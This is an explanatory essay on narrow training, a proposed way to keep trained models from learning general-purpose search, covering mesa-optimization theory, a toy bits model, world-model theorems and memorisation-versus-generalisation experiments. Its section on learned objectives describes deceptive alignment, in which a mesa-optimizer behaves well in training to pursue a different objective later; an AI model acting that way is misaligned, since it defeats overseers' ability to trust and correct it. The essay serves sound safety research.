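# Narrow training as a way to keep AI systems from learning general-purpose search

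## What is narrow training supposed to prevent?

Narrow training is a proposed safety measure in machine learning. Developers deliberately train a model on few kinds of task, with little variation in the environment and data from one restricted field, in the hope that it will not develop a general ability to search for ways of reaching goals. The reasoning is that a model facing a great variety of problems benefits from working out a solution to each as it comes, while a model facing the same few problems repeatedly may get by on stored responses. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the proposal in two sentences of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which is also the source of much of the vocabulary needed to understand it.

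### Training as selection

Programmers train a neural network instead of writing its rules by hand. They choose an objective function, which scores the network's outputs, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the network's parameters until the scores are good. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer. It is usually a form of gradient descent, a procedure that makes many thousands of small changes to the parameters, each in a direction that improves the score. It counts as an optimizer because it searches a space of possible networks for one that does well by a criterion, called the base objective.

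The score depends only on outputs, so two networks with different internal procedures can score equally well. One such procedure is a memorised policy, which maps situations seen in training to stored responses. The simplest is a lookup table with one entry per situation, but the term also covers a set of rules of thumb for particular tasks. In tic-tac-toe, a handful of rules (complete a row where possible, block the opponent's row where necessary, and a few others) gives perfect play, so the base optimizer can't raise the score by selecting anything more elaborate.

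A commuter who only drives from home to work can memorise the turns. But a navigation system for a city with 10,000 junctions would need about 100 million stored routes to cover every pair of start and end points, and one new road would put many of them out of date. A path-finding algorithm replaces the stored routes with a short procedure that works for any start and end. In the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), John Wentworth explains the standard algorithm A* using a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. A* finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, and uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which of these partial routes to explore further, rather than listing and comparing complete routes.

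Programmers wrote the search algorithm A* by hand. In learned search, training produces this kind of procedure instead. The trained model considers or constructs options at run time and picks one by some criterion.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger compared a lookup table with an optimizer that behaves identically. The table is fast but enormous, because it has to list every response. The optimizer has a short description but runs slowly, because it must generate options and choose among them each time. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the same comparison between a book of chess openings and a much shorter program that looks ahead through the consequences of moves and could, in principle, arrive at the same openings.

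People disagree about how far memorised policies can go. In the discussion under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the 2019 work on when learned search arises, one commenter maintained that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after every turn, and the first bit of the result after ten turns decides the winner. There seems to be no way to play it well without trying out the continuations. The defender of heuristics conceded this game and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of "realistic". If heuristics suffice for nearly everything people want done, broad training may not produce search either, and narrowing it would add little safety.

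Behaviour alone does not show which procedure a model contains. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer; its designer did the optimizing. On AXRP, Hubinger applied the distinction to OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It looked as if it was trying to win, but he guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics that training had selected because they won games. He also guessed that most networks of that time did no meaningful internal search, and conceded that nobody had the tools to look inside and check.

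### Why the learned objective is a safety concern

A trained model that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and his co-authors chose the Greek prefix as the opposite of "meta", because the mesa-optimizer sits below the base optimizer that trained it. A mesa-optimizer picks its outputs by a criterion called its mesa-objective. The difficulty is that no programmer specifies this objective; it is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training.

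Hubinger used mazes as an illustration on AXRP. A developer trains a model on small mazes, rewarding it for reaching the end, which is always marked with a green arrow. The developer then puts the model in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may be unable to navigate them, it may go to the end as intended, or it may navigate well but go to the arrow. The developer could not have predicted which from the training record, because "reach the end" and "reach the arrow" required the same moves in every training maze.

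The model that heads for the arrow is the troubling one, because a model that searches can adapt its actions to an unfamiliar maze while pursuing the wrong goal. A memorised policy will often just blunder there, which is easy to notice and has limited effects. Hubinger and colleagues name two dangers. A system may come to run a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended, and take extreme actions outside its intended scope. Even where optimization is acceptable, its target may be wrong. Their strongest warning is about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer is capable enough to behave well during training because doing so serves a different objective later.

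A mesa-optimizer is not necessarily misaligned, though. Its mesa-objective may agree with the base objective in new situations too, as one of the co-authors confirmed in a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. But good performance in training does not show that it will. The 2019 paper calls the problem of ensuring this agreement the inner alignment problem. Prevention is appealing because a developer who reliably avoids mesa-optimizers has no inner alignment problem to solve. The developer would still have to choose a base objective that captures what people want.

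### General-purpose and domain-specific search

The range of goals a search can handle matters a great deal for narrow training. The 2019 definition of an optimizer leaves this range out, but johnswentworth's definition of general-purpose search centres on it. Under his definition, general-purpose search is a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Its key property is that it is retargetable, meaning that the same process produces a different plan when given a different goal. Wentworth's example is an acquaintance whose job had included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The acquaintance had done most of these things only once, so he is very unlikely to have had a stored routine for each.

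The definition covers only planning, not other parts of problem-solving such as gathering information, building a model of the situation and carrying out the plan. It does not require the searcher to solve every conceivable problem, or to list whole plans and discard the bad ones, which would be too slow for anything complicated. The searcher can work out a plan one part at a time, as a person planning a trip to the shops first finds a free hour and then considers which shop is near.

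Domain-specific search works only on the goals and rules of one domain. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is searching in the full sense, but it considers only chess moves and evaluates only chess positions. It can't be given a goal such as finding housing for 13 people.

The line between narrow and general-purpose search is blurred. A* accepts any start and end on any map, which makes it retargetable, but it only returns paths. The phrase "fairly broad" in the definition is also imprecise. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's post, complained that the definition might even admit matrix inversion, which solves a whole class of equations directly, without weighing alternatives. *Searching for Search* points out that a system with a single overall target may still benefit from a retargetable search procedure, because it can break its problem into subproblems,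 each with its own target. In chess, those targets might be winning a piece or parrying a threat. These are still chess goals, so this kind of retargetability does not by itself enable a system to search outside its domain.

Narrow training can have a stronger aim, that the model does not search at all, or a weaker one, that any search it learns stays within its domain. Many of the safety worries concern only a failure of the weaker aim, since Hubinger and colleagues single out objectives and optimization procedures that generalize to the real world as the dangerous ones. A network that has learned to look ahead in chess would be a mesa-optimizer by their definition and would defeat the stronger aim, but it would not yet be able to plan anything except chess.

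General-purpose search also complicates the idea of a mesa-objective, because a procedure that accepts any goal has no fixed goal of its own. Another part of the model must supply one. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made the related point that a model may contain an optimizer without being one itself, using it sometimes to predict other agents and sometimes to make plans. The safety question for such a model is then how it chooses the goals it gives to the search.

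### The proposal of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favour mesa-optimizers, because search can find the right action for each new case, while fixed rules would have to cover all cases in advance. Under the heading "Task restriction", they therefore suggest that one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely might be to "keep the tasks on which AI systems are trained highly restricted". Drawing on Eric Drexler, they add that many separate AI services might together offer what a single general system would and remain competitive.

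The paper hedges every step of this proposal and reports no experiment. It deliberately keeps to theory, on the grounds that mesa-optimization would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and that no one could reliably tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer. By the paper's own account, restricting the training environment makes mesa-optimization less likely but does not rule it out. In its example, the training environment is one long, complicated maze. A list of all the turns takes a lot of storage, while a method for solving mazes in general is short. A base optimizer with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze-solver from a single maze.

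### What a developer can narrow

"Restricted tasks" can refer to several measures. A developer can limit the set of tasks, for instance by training a model only on chess. They can limit the variation within a task, for instance by using one maze instead of a million or by always starting from the same position. They can also limit the content of the data, for instance by including protein structures but no text written by people.

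Narrowing training in one of these ways can leave it broad in the others. Chess is a single task, but it has a vast number of possible positions, and Hubinger and colleagues cite chess, Go and shogi as games whose diverse, branching nature makes search attractive. Restricting a model to one of these games reduces the number of tasks but does little to reduce variation. Predicting the next word of a text is also formally a single task, but if the texts come from all over the internet, a model that does it well has to deal with recipes, legal disputes and computer programs. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote on how to count the distinct cases in an environment. It is unclear, for example, whether an environment that keeps its broad features fixed and randomises every detail is more diverse than one that contains two very different families of similar cases.

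Content also matters because people often act as optimizers, a point the paper treats separately from diversity. A model that has to predict people may need some machinery for reasoning about optimization, and it could use that machinery to optimize. Hubinger and his co-authors note that this can happen even when the task isn't explicitly about people, as long as people generated the data. A narrow task with human-made data may therefore carry a risk that an equally narrow task in chemistry does not. When the host of AXRP asked how one might avoid mesa-optimizers, Hubinger pointed to models for fields such as chemistry and protein folding, where there are no humans to model. He accepted that such models would be little help to someone who wanted an AI chief executive.

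All of these measures act during training, unlike the much more common practice of restricting a broadly trained model to a narrow use. For example, a railway company might take a language model trained on a large part of the internet and allow it to answer only questions about timetables. Instructions and filters then restrict the model's inputs and outputs, which may well prevent some harm, but they do not change the parameters that broad training selected. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so any search procedure the model learned is still there, even if answering questions about timetables never uses it.

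Fine-tuning falls somewhere between the two. It means training an existing model further on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. This changes the model's parameters, but broad pretraining, the long first stage of training on very large and mixed data, has already shaped them. A fine-tuned timetable assistant, for example, has had narrow training only in its last stage.

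## Why would a narrow task make search unnecessary?

The base optimizer can do the work of finding good actions during training, by tuning stored responses, or the trained model can do it at run time, by searching. Hubinger and colleagues use a small mathematical model of this choice to support their claim that varied environments favour search. Their model also gives a rough idea of how narrow a task has to be before search stops being worthwhile.

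### The 2019 model

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits. One bit halves a set of candidates, so ten bits narrow it to about one in a thousand. They hypothesise that performing consistently at any given level takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the trained model's own search.

Suppose an environment contains N instances, for example N mazes, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. If the trained model does no search, training has to divide these bits among all the instances, so each gets P/N.

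Now suppose that the trained model can also search, which adds x bits at run time. The base optimizer first has to find a model with this ability, and that uses up f(x) bits of the training budget. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning stored responses, again spread over N instances. The x bits need no spreading, because the model runs its search afresh on whichever instance it meets. Each instance therefore receives a total of

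(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The model assumes that the base optimizer settles on the value of x that makes this total largest, as long as f(x) does not exceed P. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays the same, so search becomes more and more favourable.

The paper gives no values for f(x), so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Let P be 1000 and let f(x) be 200 + 10x for any x above zero. The 200 bits are the cost of finding any search procedure at all, and each bit of search costs ten more. Without search, each instance gets 1000/N bits. With search, it gets

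800/N + x(1 − 10/N).

When N is below 10, the bracket is negative, so more search reduces the bits each instance gets. When N is above 10, every extra bit of search helps, so the best searcher is the strongest one the training budget allows. That is x = 80, which gives every instance 80 bits whatever the value of N. This exceeds 1000/N when N is above 12.5. Between 10 and 12.5, extra search helps, but not enough to make up for the initial 200 bits.

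| Instances (N) | Bits without search | Bits with full search | Bits with search capped at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 15 | 67 | 80 | 67 |
| 20 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 44 |

In general, x bits of search are better than none when N is greater than f(x)/x, the average number of training bits needed per bit of search. P matters only because it limits how much search training can produce. A budget of 2000 bits produces a stronger searcher, which spreads the initial 200 bits over more bits of search and lowers the crossover to 11.1. At 10,000 bits the crossover is 10.2, and it never drops below 10. Longer training therefore reduces the variety a developer can allow without making search worthwhile. The effect is small at these budgets but large at smaller ones. With 300 bits the crossover is 30, and 200 bits or fewer produce no search.

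The last column of the table reflects a limit that Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote. A trained model has limited computing power at run time, so x has a maximum. If the maximum is 40, the searcher takes 600 bits, 400 remain for stored responses, and search does better only when N is above 15. With a maximum of 10, N has to be above 30. Limiting the computation behind each answer therefore makes search less advantageous, as narrowing the task does. It also removes the effect of longer training, because extra bits can't add search that the model has no time to run.

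Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. I think the least realistic one is that every instance needs a completely different policy.

Real tasks share structure. A driver who has learned to stop at red lights can use that rule at every junction in the city, so 10,000 junctions pose far fewer than 10,000 separate problems. This makes N hard to count, so nobody could use the formula to work out a safe number of tasks. Experimenters have since measured where small networks switch from memorising to a general method, but the formula does not predict the values they found.

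Gradient descent may also fail to find the best x. It changes a network in small steps, each of which has to improve the score or at least not lower it much. Half a search algorithm may be useless, in which case gradual improvement can't produce a whole one. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. It could keep search from appearing until well past the point where it would help.

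### Is search equally cheap to find everywhere?

The model treats f(x) as independent of N, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in every environment. In the online discussion of the argument, one commenter called this plainly false for any realistic searcher. A useful searcher has to contain what training has learned about the environment, or it will repeat that work at run time. The difficulty of search also depends heavily on the structure of the problem. Finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but very hard in networks generally.

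One of the co-authors agreed that the difficulty of finding a searcher would vary between environments, but replied that the model assumes only that it varies much less than the amount of optimization they require. The exchange ended with the commenter saying they had the opposite intuition.

The disagreement affects the result considerably. Suppose, in the example, that each additional instance adds 10 bits to the optimization needed to find a searcher, because the searcher needs some information specific to each. With P = 1000, search then does better than stored responses only when there are between 16 and 64 instances. Above that range, finding a searcher that can handle them all takes too many bits, and stored responses do better even though they are spread thinly. With P = 10,000, the range is 11 to 969. So if the commenter is right, variety encourages search only where training is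 long enough to find a searcher that can handle it, which is broadly true of the largest AI models but not of most small experiments.

### Short programs and the single maze

A bias towards simplicity can also favour search, regardless of the number of instances. Hubinger and colleagues observe that base optimizers generally favour simpler models. Developers sometimes penalise large parameter values, a network's size limits what it can store, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. When good performance requires a complicated policy, this bias favours a compressed version of the policy, which can be a search procedure.

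Compression helps most when the details of a task vary but the same broad strategy works throughout. In chess, for instance, looking ahead with the help of some rules of thumb works in every position. But a network that has to learn random labels for random images has no pattern to exploit, so compression is unlikely to help it.

The 2019 paper's single long maze is a difficult case for narrow training. Suppose each junction on the route offers three ways on. Recording the right one takes about 1.6 bits, so a route with 10,000 junctions takes about 16,000 bits. If a general path-finding program took 4000 bits, it would be the shorter solution for any route with more than about 2500 junctions. These sizes are again only illustrative. The general program does not need to store the maze, which it receives as input. Strong enough pressure for short programs would therefore favour it.

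The toy model gives the opposite answer. With N = 1, stored responses receive all 1000 bits, because full search offers only 80. Which answer is right depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions. If the preference is strong, a developer needs to keep the solution short as well as the number of tasks small. Tic-tac-toe meets both conditions, but the long maze fails the first. Even if training on the maze did produce search, it would be domain-specific, so it would defeat only the stronger aim of preventing search altogether.

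Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to discourage learned search, whereas a penalty on length encourages it. A searcher is short but slow, so penalizing running time favors working out useful rules of thumb during training. They also suggest writing the search procedure by hand and using training only to supply the objective, since a model that already has a good search procedure gains less from learning another. The resulting system would still search, but its programmers would know where the search was.

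### The cost of searching at run time

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) disputes that training favours short programs in the sense that would lead to search. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than computer time. With no limit on computing, the shortest solution to a problem is usually some kind of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is hopelessly slow.

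Gradient descent works under different conditions, because the network's architecture fixes in advance how many steps of computation it can perform and how much memory it has for intermediate results. Training then adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within those limits. Search uses computation that could have run a better policy directly, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions nearly enough to make up for this. He expects training to produce something closer to a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

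A commenter defended the compression argument by saying that simple behaviours correspond to a larger share of all possible parameter settings than complicated ones do, so training from a random starting point is more likely to produce one. Vendrov replied that this needs further assumptions. For instance, if a model consists of a single square grid of numbers, its behaviour generally has no shorter description than the grid itself. He thought that large networks generalize because gradient descent finds functions that are small by a mathematical measure of size, which is not the same as having a short description.

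The dispute is partly about what "search" means. Vendrov defines it as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. John Wentworth objected in the comments that capable searchers evaluate few complete candidates. People spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and still solve a wide range of problems. Wentworth's definition counts this as general-purpose search, while Vendrov would call it "not very search-like". Vendrov's argument therefore applies mainly to brute-force search. Much of it would not apply to an efficient planner that accepts many different goals, which would be more worrying to find in a trained model.

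Vendrov also makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. There are no shortcuts in such a domain, so search takes little or no extra computation, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favor it. This fits the reasoning behind narrow training quite well, since variety in a task creates a need for search only to the extent that a few rules of thumb can't cover it.

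His picture of a fixed allowance fits a network that produces its answer in one pass. Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out that a model that can save and recall intermediate results has more time to compute, which makes search easier to carry out. A language model that writes out pages of reasoning before it answers can do this, because everything it has written becomes input for the next step. In the toy model, its maximum x is much higher, so the computation needed for run-time search is a weaker reason to doubt that such a language model would use search.

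### How far can heuristics go?

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network without a built-in search procedure would plausibly have to learn something like one to play chess well. The commenter who held that heuristics could reach any level of performance replied that a large enough network could store a good move for every position. Even with realistic resources, the commenter expected a very large set of learned heuristics to play well.

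AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search procedure that programmers wrote by hand. One of the co-authors believed that the network alone played chess at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman. This is some evidence that heuristics can work well without search, but it is inconclusive because the co-author suspected that the network did some search internally, and there was no way to look inside and check. The co-author thought the difference was one of degree, and that heuristics would do fairly well in a varied environment but search would do better. The commenter maintained that any internal search would disappear if the network were enlarged and retrained.

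The commenter retreated to "realistic" tasks because of the hash game, with its scrambled string of letters, but the game is a less clear-cut counterexample than it looks. If it always starts from an empty string and lasts ten turns, a player has to move in only 1023 positions, and a small table can hold the right move for each. The proposer also described a one-player version that starts from a random string. For that version, the table would need a new set of entries for every possible start, and the scrambling leaves no obvious pattern for a rule of thumb to use. The rules are almost the same in both versions. The need for search comes from the variation in the starting point, so a developer could remove that need by fixing the starting point.

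Another participant described a child learning logic puzzles. The child began each new game with a lot of trial and error and backtracking, then came to recognise solutions sooner, sometimes at first sight. When the puzzles became harder or changed in kind, the trial and error returned. This is only one anecdote, but it matches the pattern that narrow training relies on, in which repetition replaces search with recognition until the problems become unfamiliar.

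Heuristics are not automatically safe, however, because a system could still competently pursue the wrong goal without using search. The commenter who defended heuristics expected broad training to produce systems with wide-ranging abilities but no clear separation between a goal and a search procedure. They thought such systems might be safer than the mesa-optimizers of the 2019 argument, or might be more dangerous, for example because their objectives could change.

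### What competence at many goals requires

Another objection raised in the same discussion is that search copes well with new situations only if the searcher knows which options it has, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. So it matters whether training on varied goals also produces an accurate picture of the environment, and there is a mathematical result on this question.

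*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. In each state the agent chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. A world model here means an approximation of these transition probabilities. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in this state at the next step". A goal may also offer alternative sequences, in which case completing any one of them is enough. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

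They prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out the transition probabilities. If the true probability of some transition is p, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a transition happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 subgoals allows that probability to be estimated to within about 0.075. With at most 11 subgoals, the error bound is about 0.24, which is too loose to be much use. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate world model. Even for an agent with a high failure rate, the bound shrinks towards zero as its goals get longer.

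The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Imagine a robot and a door that opens on 35% of pushes. The robot can press a left button and aim for at most six openings in 20 pushes, or press a right button and aim for more than six. An optimal robot presses the right button, because more than six openings is more likely. If the threshold moves from six to seven, it presses the left button. From the point at which it switches, we can infer that the door opens on roughly a third of pushes, without asking the robot about the door or looking at its internal workings.

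Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals of every length. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, which fell as the agents became competent at longer goals. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which are rarely reliable at everything, though the environment was tiny.

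The result is different for myopic agents, which only pursue goals that the next state can satisfy. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, by constructing an agent that is optimal whatever those probabilities are. A developer who wants to avoid a learned world model can therefore limit how far ahead a task requires the agent to act, as well as the variety of tasks.

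The theorem assumes competence at every goal of up to n subgoals, but its proof uses only a small selection of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement further by using goals with just two alternative sequences. The bet about 20 pushes, by contrast, covers every possible order of openings and failures, which is more than a million sequences. For a door that opens on 20% of pushes, the choice might be between one opening and several failures in a row. Seven failures in a row are slightly likelier than one opening, and eight are less likely, so an optimal agent switches its choice between seven and eight. That switch places the door's probability of opening between about 0.19 and 0.20.

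With these simpler goals, the error also falls faster as the goals get longer, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. The number of goals the agent must be competent at still grows exponentially with their length, but it originally grew doubly exponentially. For suboptimal agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half.

Cifuentes extends the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The second extension defines goals by the true state of the environment, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. After the first choice, moving at random is optimal because the goals set no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered, and that an agent with goals defined by its own observations might not need to know the underlying probabilities.

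The 2026 result shows that less generality is enough to force a system to learn how its environment works. But the theorems cover only the environment in which the agent is competent, so restricting the domain still restricts the world model the agent needs. For example, an agent that can reach many different positions on a game board has to encode how the game works, but the theorems don't imply that it knows anything about banks or laboratories.

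### A world model without search

A system can contain a world model and never search. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an enormous lookup table that lists the best action for every combination of goal and history would meet the theorem's definition of a competent agent, and an investigator could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. But at run time, the system only looks up a response. The entries were calculated earlier, and the investigator's computer does the calculation that recovers the probabilities.

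Such a table would soon become impractical. Even for an environment with two states and two actions, Cifuentes's formula for the simpler goals gives roughly a trillion of them at a length of five subgoals. A real network competent at all of these would need a more compact method, and the compression argument applies again. But that method could be something other than search, such as a set of heuristics that many goals share or a direct calculation that never compares alternatives.

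A learned world model may still make search easier to acquire. Search requires predicting the consequences of actions, so a network that can already do this has less left to learn. In the toy model, this would mean a smaller f(x) and a lower crossover. This is plausible, but neither theorem establishes it. To find out whether a network uses its world model to plan, researchers have to examine its internal computations, as they have done with networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

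## How many different tasks can a network memorise before it learns a general method?

A memorised solution is easier to tell apart from a general method than heuristics are from search, because only the general method works on tasks left out of training. Several groups have trained many copies of a small network, varying the diversity of the training tasks from copy to copy, and looked for the diversity threshold, the level of diversity at which the copies start to succeed on new tasks.

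Most of these experiments use in-context learning. The network's input contains some solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, and its parameters stay fixed while it answers. A network that has memorised its training tasks can only use the examples to identify which of those tasks it has been given, while one that has learned a general method can use them to solve a task that was never in the training data.

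### Scrambled digits

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with one fixed random transformation and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labelled 7. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sequences of 100 images from one task to predict each label from the images and labels before it.

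The test compares accuracy at the start and end of a sequence. With few training tasks, the network answered well from the first image and did not improve, because it had memorised the tasks. With more tasks, it improved during the sequence, but only on tasks from training. With more still, it also improved on new scramblings and on pictures of clothing. Trained only on digits, it classified clothing with 62% accuracy after seeing 99 labelled examples, compared with 10% for guessing. The network needed at least 8,192 training tasks to learn in this general way.

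Kirsch and colleagues examined the last change more closely by training a smaller transformer from 32 random starting points at each number of tasks. Nearly every run ended in one of two clusters, memorised solutions or general ones. At about 6,000 tasks, some runs began to land in the general cluster, and with larger numbers all of them did. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance, so a developer who sees one run memorise its tasks can't assume that the next will.

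All these tasks used images of handwritten digits, which are narrow content by most standards, and only the scrambling made the tasks diverse. Developers often transform images in simpler ways to get more out of a small dataset, and Kirsch and colleagues conclude that such augmentation is an effective way to produce general learning. A developer who wants to prevent general learning would have to count the transformed versions as well as the original data.

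### Two solutions to a regression problem

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem whose memorised and general solutions can both be written down exactly. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. An example has eight random inputs and an answer, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by the task's numbers, plus some noise. The network sees up to 16 examples and predicts the next answer. Training uses a fixed set of tasks, and the largest set had about a million.

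The best predictor for the training tasks compares the examples with every stored w and takes a weighted average,

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M,

where the weight pᵢ is larger the better wᵢ fits the examples. This predictor can only return blends of tasks it has stored. The best predictor for all possible tasks is ridge regression, a standard statistical formula,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y hold the inputs and answers of the examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. It calculates ŵ from the examples and stores no tasks at all.

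Raventós and colleagues measured how close a transformer's predictions came to the memorised solution and to ridge regression, the general method. The predictions shifted gradually from the first to the second as the number of tasks grew, so they located the threshold by giving the network more data on the same tasks. More data moved its predictions towards the memorised solution below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even on the training tasks, where the memorised solution would have scored better. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for an eight-layer transformer, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a four-layer one with smaller internal representations.

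Staying below this threshold does not guarantee pure memorisation. The eight-layer transformer matched the memorised solution only up to about 64 tasks. Between there and the threshold, it did better on new tasks than the memorised solution, though not as well as ridge regression. To check whether the transformer had merely stored the tasks imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues compared it with a deliberately blurred version of the memorised solution. At a moderate number of training tasks, the transformer beat the blurred version too.

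The threshold at which a network switched from memorising tasks to learning a general method rose with the size of the problem, to roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. This growth is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the length of the list. A developer who makes a task more complicated can therefore train on only somewhat more tasks before reaching the threshold.

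The kind of network can affect the threshold far more. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) deals with linear attention, a simplified transformer easier to analyse mathematically. This network switches from memorising to a general method when the number of tasks equals the length of the list, even if the training tasks have additional structure. The theory is for very long lists, but applied to a list of eight it would put the threshold at eight tasks, about two thousand times lower than in the transformer experiment.

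### When a fixed habit is better

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) had earlier studied when training produces an agent that adapts to its situation and when it produces one with a fixed habit. Their agent has a lifetime of T turns and pulls one of two levers on each turn. The first lever always gives a reward of zero. The second gives a random reward around an average, μ, that stays the same within a lifetime but changes from one lifetime to the next. These averages follow a bell curve centred on −1, so the second lever is usually the worse choice.

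The agent can try the second lever n times and then keep to whichever lever looks better. Its expected total reward is

−n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ and E denotes an average over lifetimes. Each trial costs one point on average. The benefit comes in the remaining T − n turns, if the second lever turns out to pay.

A simplified case with no noise, where one pull reveals μ, shows how much the spread of the averages matters. If the averages have a standard deviation of 1, the second lever is better in 16% of lifetimes, and trying it is worthwhile in any lifetime longer than about 13 turns. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the second lever is better in only 2% of lifetimes, and trying it is worthwhile only in lifetimes longer than about 236 turns. For an agent with 100 turns, halving the spread makes a fixed habit the better strategy.

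Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one turn to the next, across a grid of spreads and noise levels. They tested each network by adding a second lever that was certain to be worse and counting how often the network pulled it. A network with a fixed habit never pulled it. The results followed the theory, with networks in one region of the grid having fixed habits and those in another exploring. Near the border, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points split between fixed habits and exploration, much like the two clusters of transformers.

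The number of distinct tasks was unlimited here, because every lifetime had a new average. The agent developed a fixed habit when the spread of averages was small, or when it had too little time to learn from noisy rewards. In the second case, adapting could have been very useful, but the agent would have finished learning too late to benefit. A developer might therefore discourage adaptation by keeping episodes short, even when the tasks can't be made more alike.

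### How far apart the tasks lie

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) directly varied how spread out the training tasks were in the regression problem. Each task was a vector of ten numbers, scaled to a fixed length so that all tasks lay on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The angle between two points on the sphere measures how different the tasks are. All training tasks came from a cap around one pole. The cap's edge was set between 15° and 180° from the pole, and at 180° the cap covered the whole sphere.

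They trained ten-layer transformers on these caps and tested them on tasks at every distance from the pole. If the cap reached less than about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside it and poorly outside. From about 120° upwards, they did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. Noise in the answers raised the threshold to about 135°. As with the levers, every training sequence used a new task, so even a practically unlimited supply of tasks did not produce a general method when the tasks were too similar.

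A cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, but the threshold was still close to 120°, so coverage alone doesn't explain the threshold. The result is fairly encouraging for narrow training, because a set of tasks had to extend well beyond half the sphere before the method worked everywhere. But partial success outside the cap began at about 45°. In one nonlinear version of the problem, the transition came at about 60°, or at 135° when the problem's parameters were chosen differently.

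To see how number and spread interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models with between 4 and 2,048 tasks and with caps of every size. They found three kinds of result:

| Training tasks | New tasks from the same cap | Tasks far outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Poor | Poor |
| Many, close together | Good | Poor |
| Many, widely spread | Good | Good |

A network of the middle kind has a method that works throughout one region and fails elsewhere. This resembles the weaker aim of narrow training, which is to keep whatever the model learns within its domain. The comparison suggests that a developer with this aim could include many tasks as long as they are similar. Pure memorisation would also require limiting the number of tasks.

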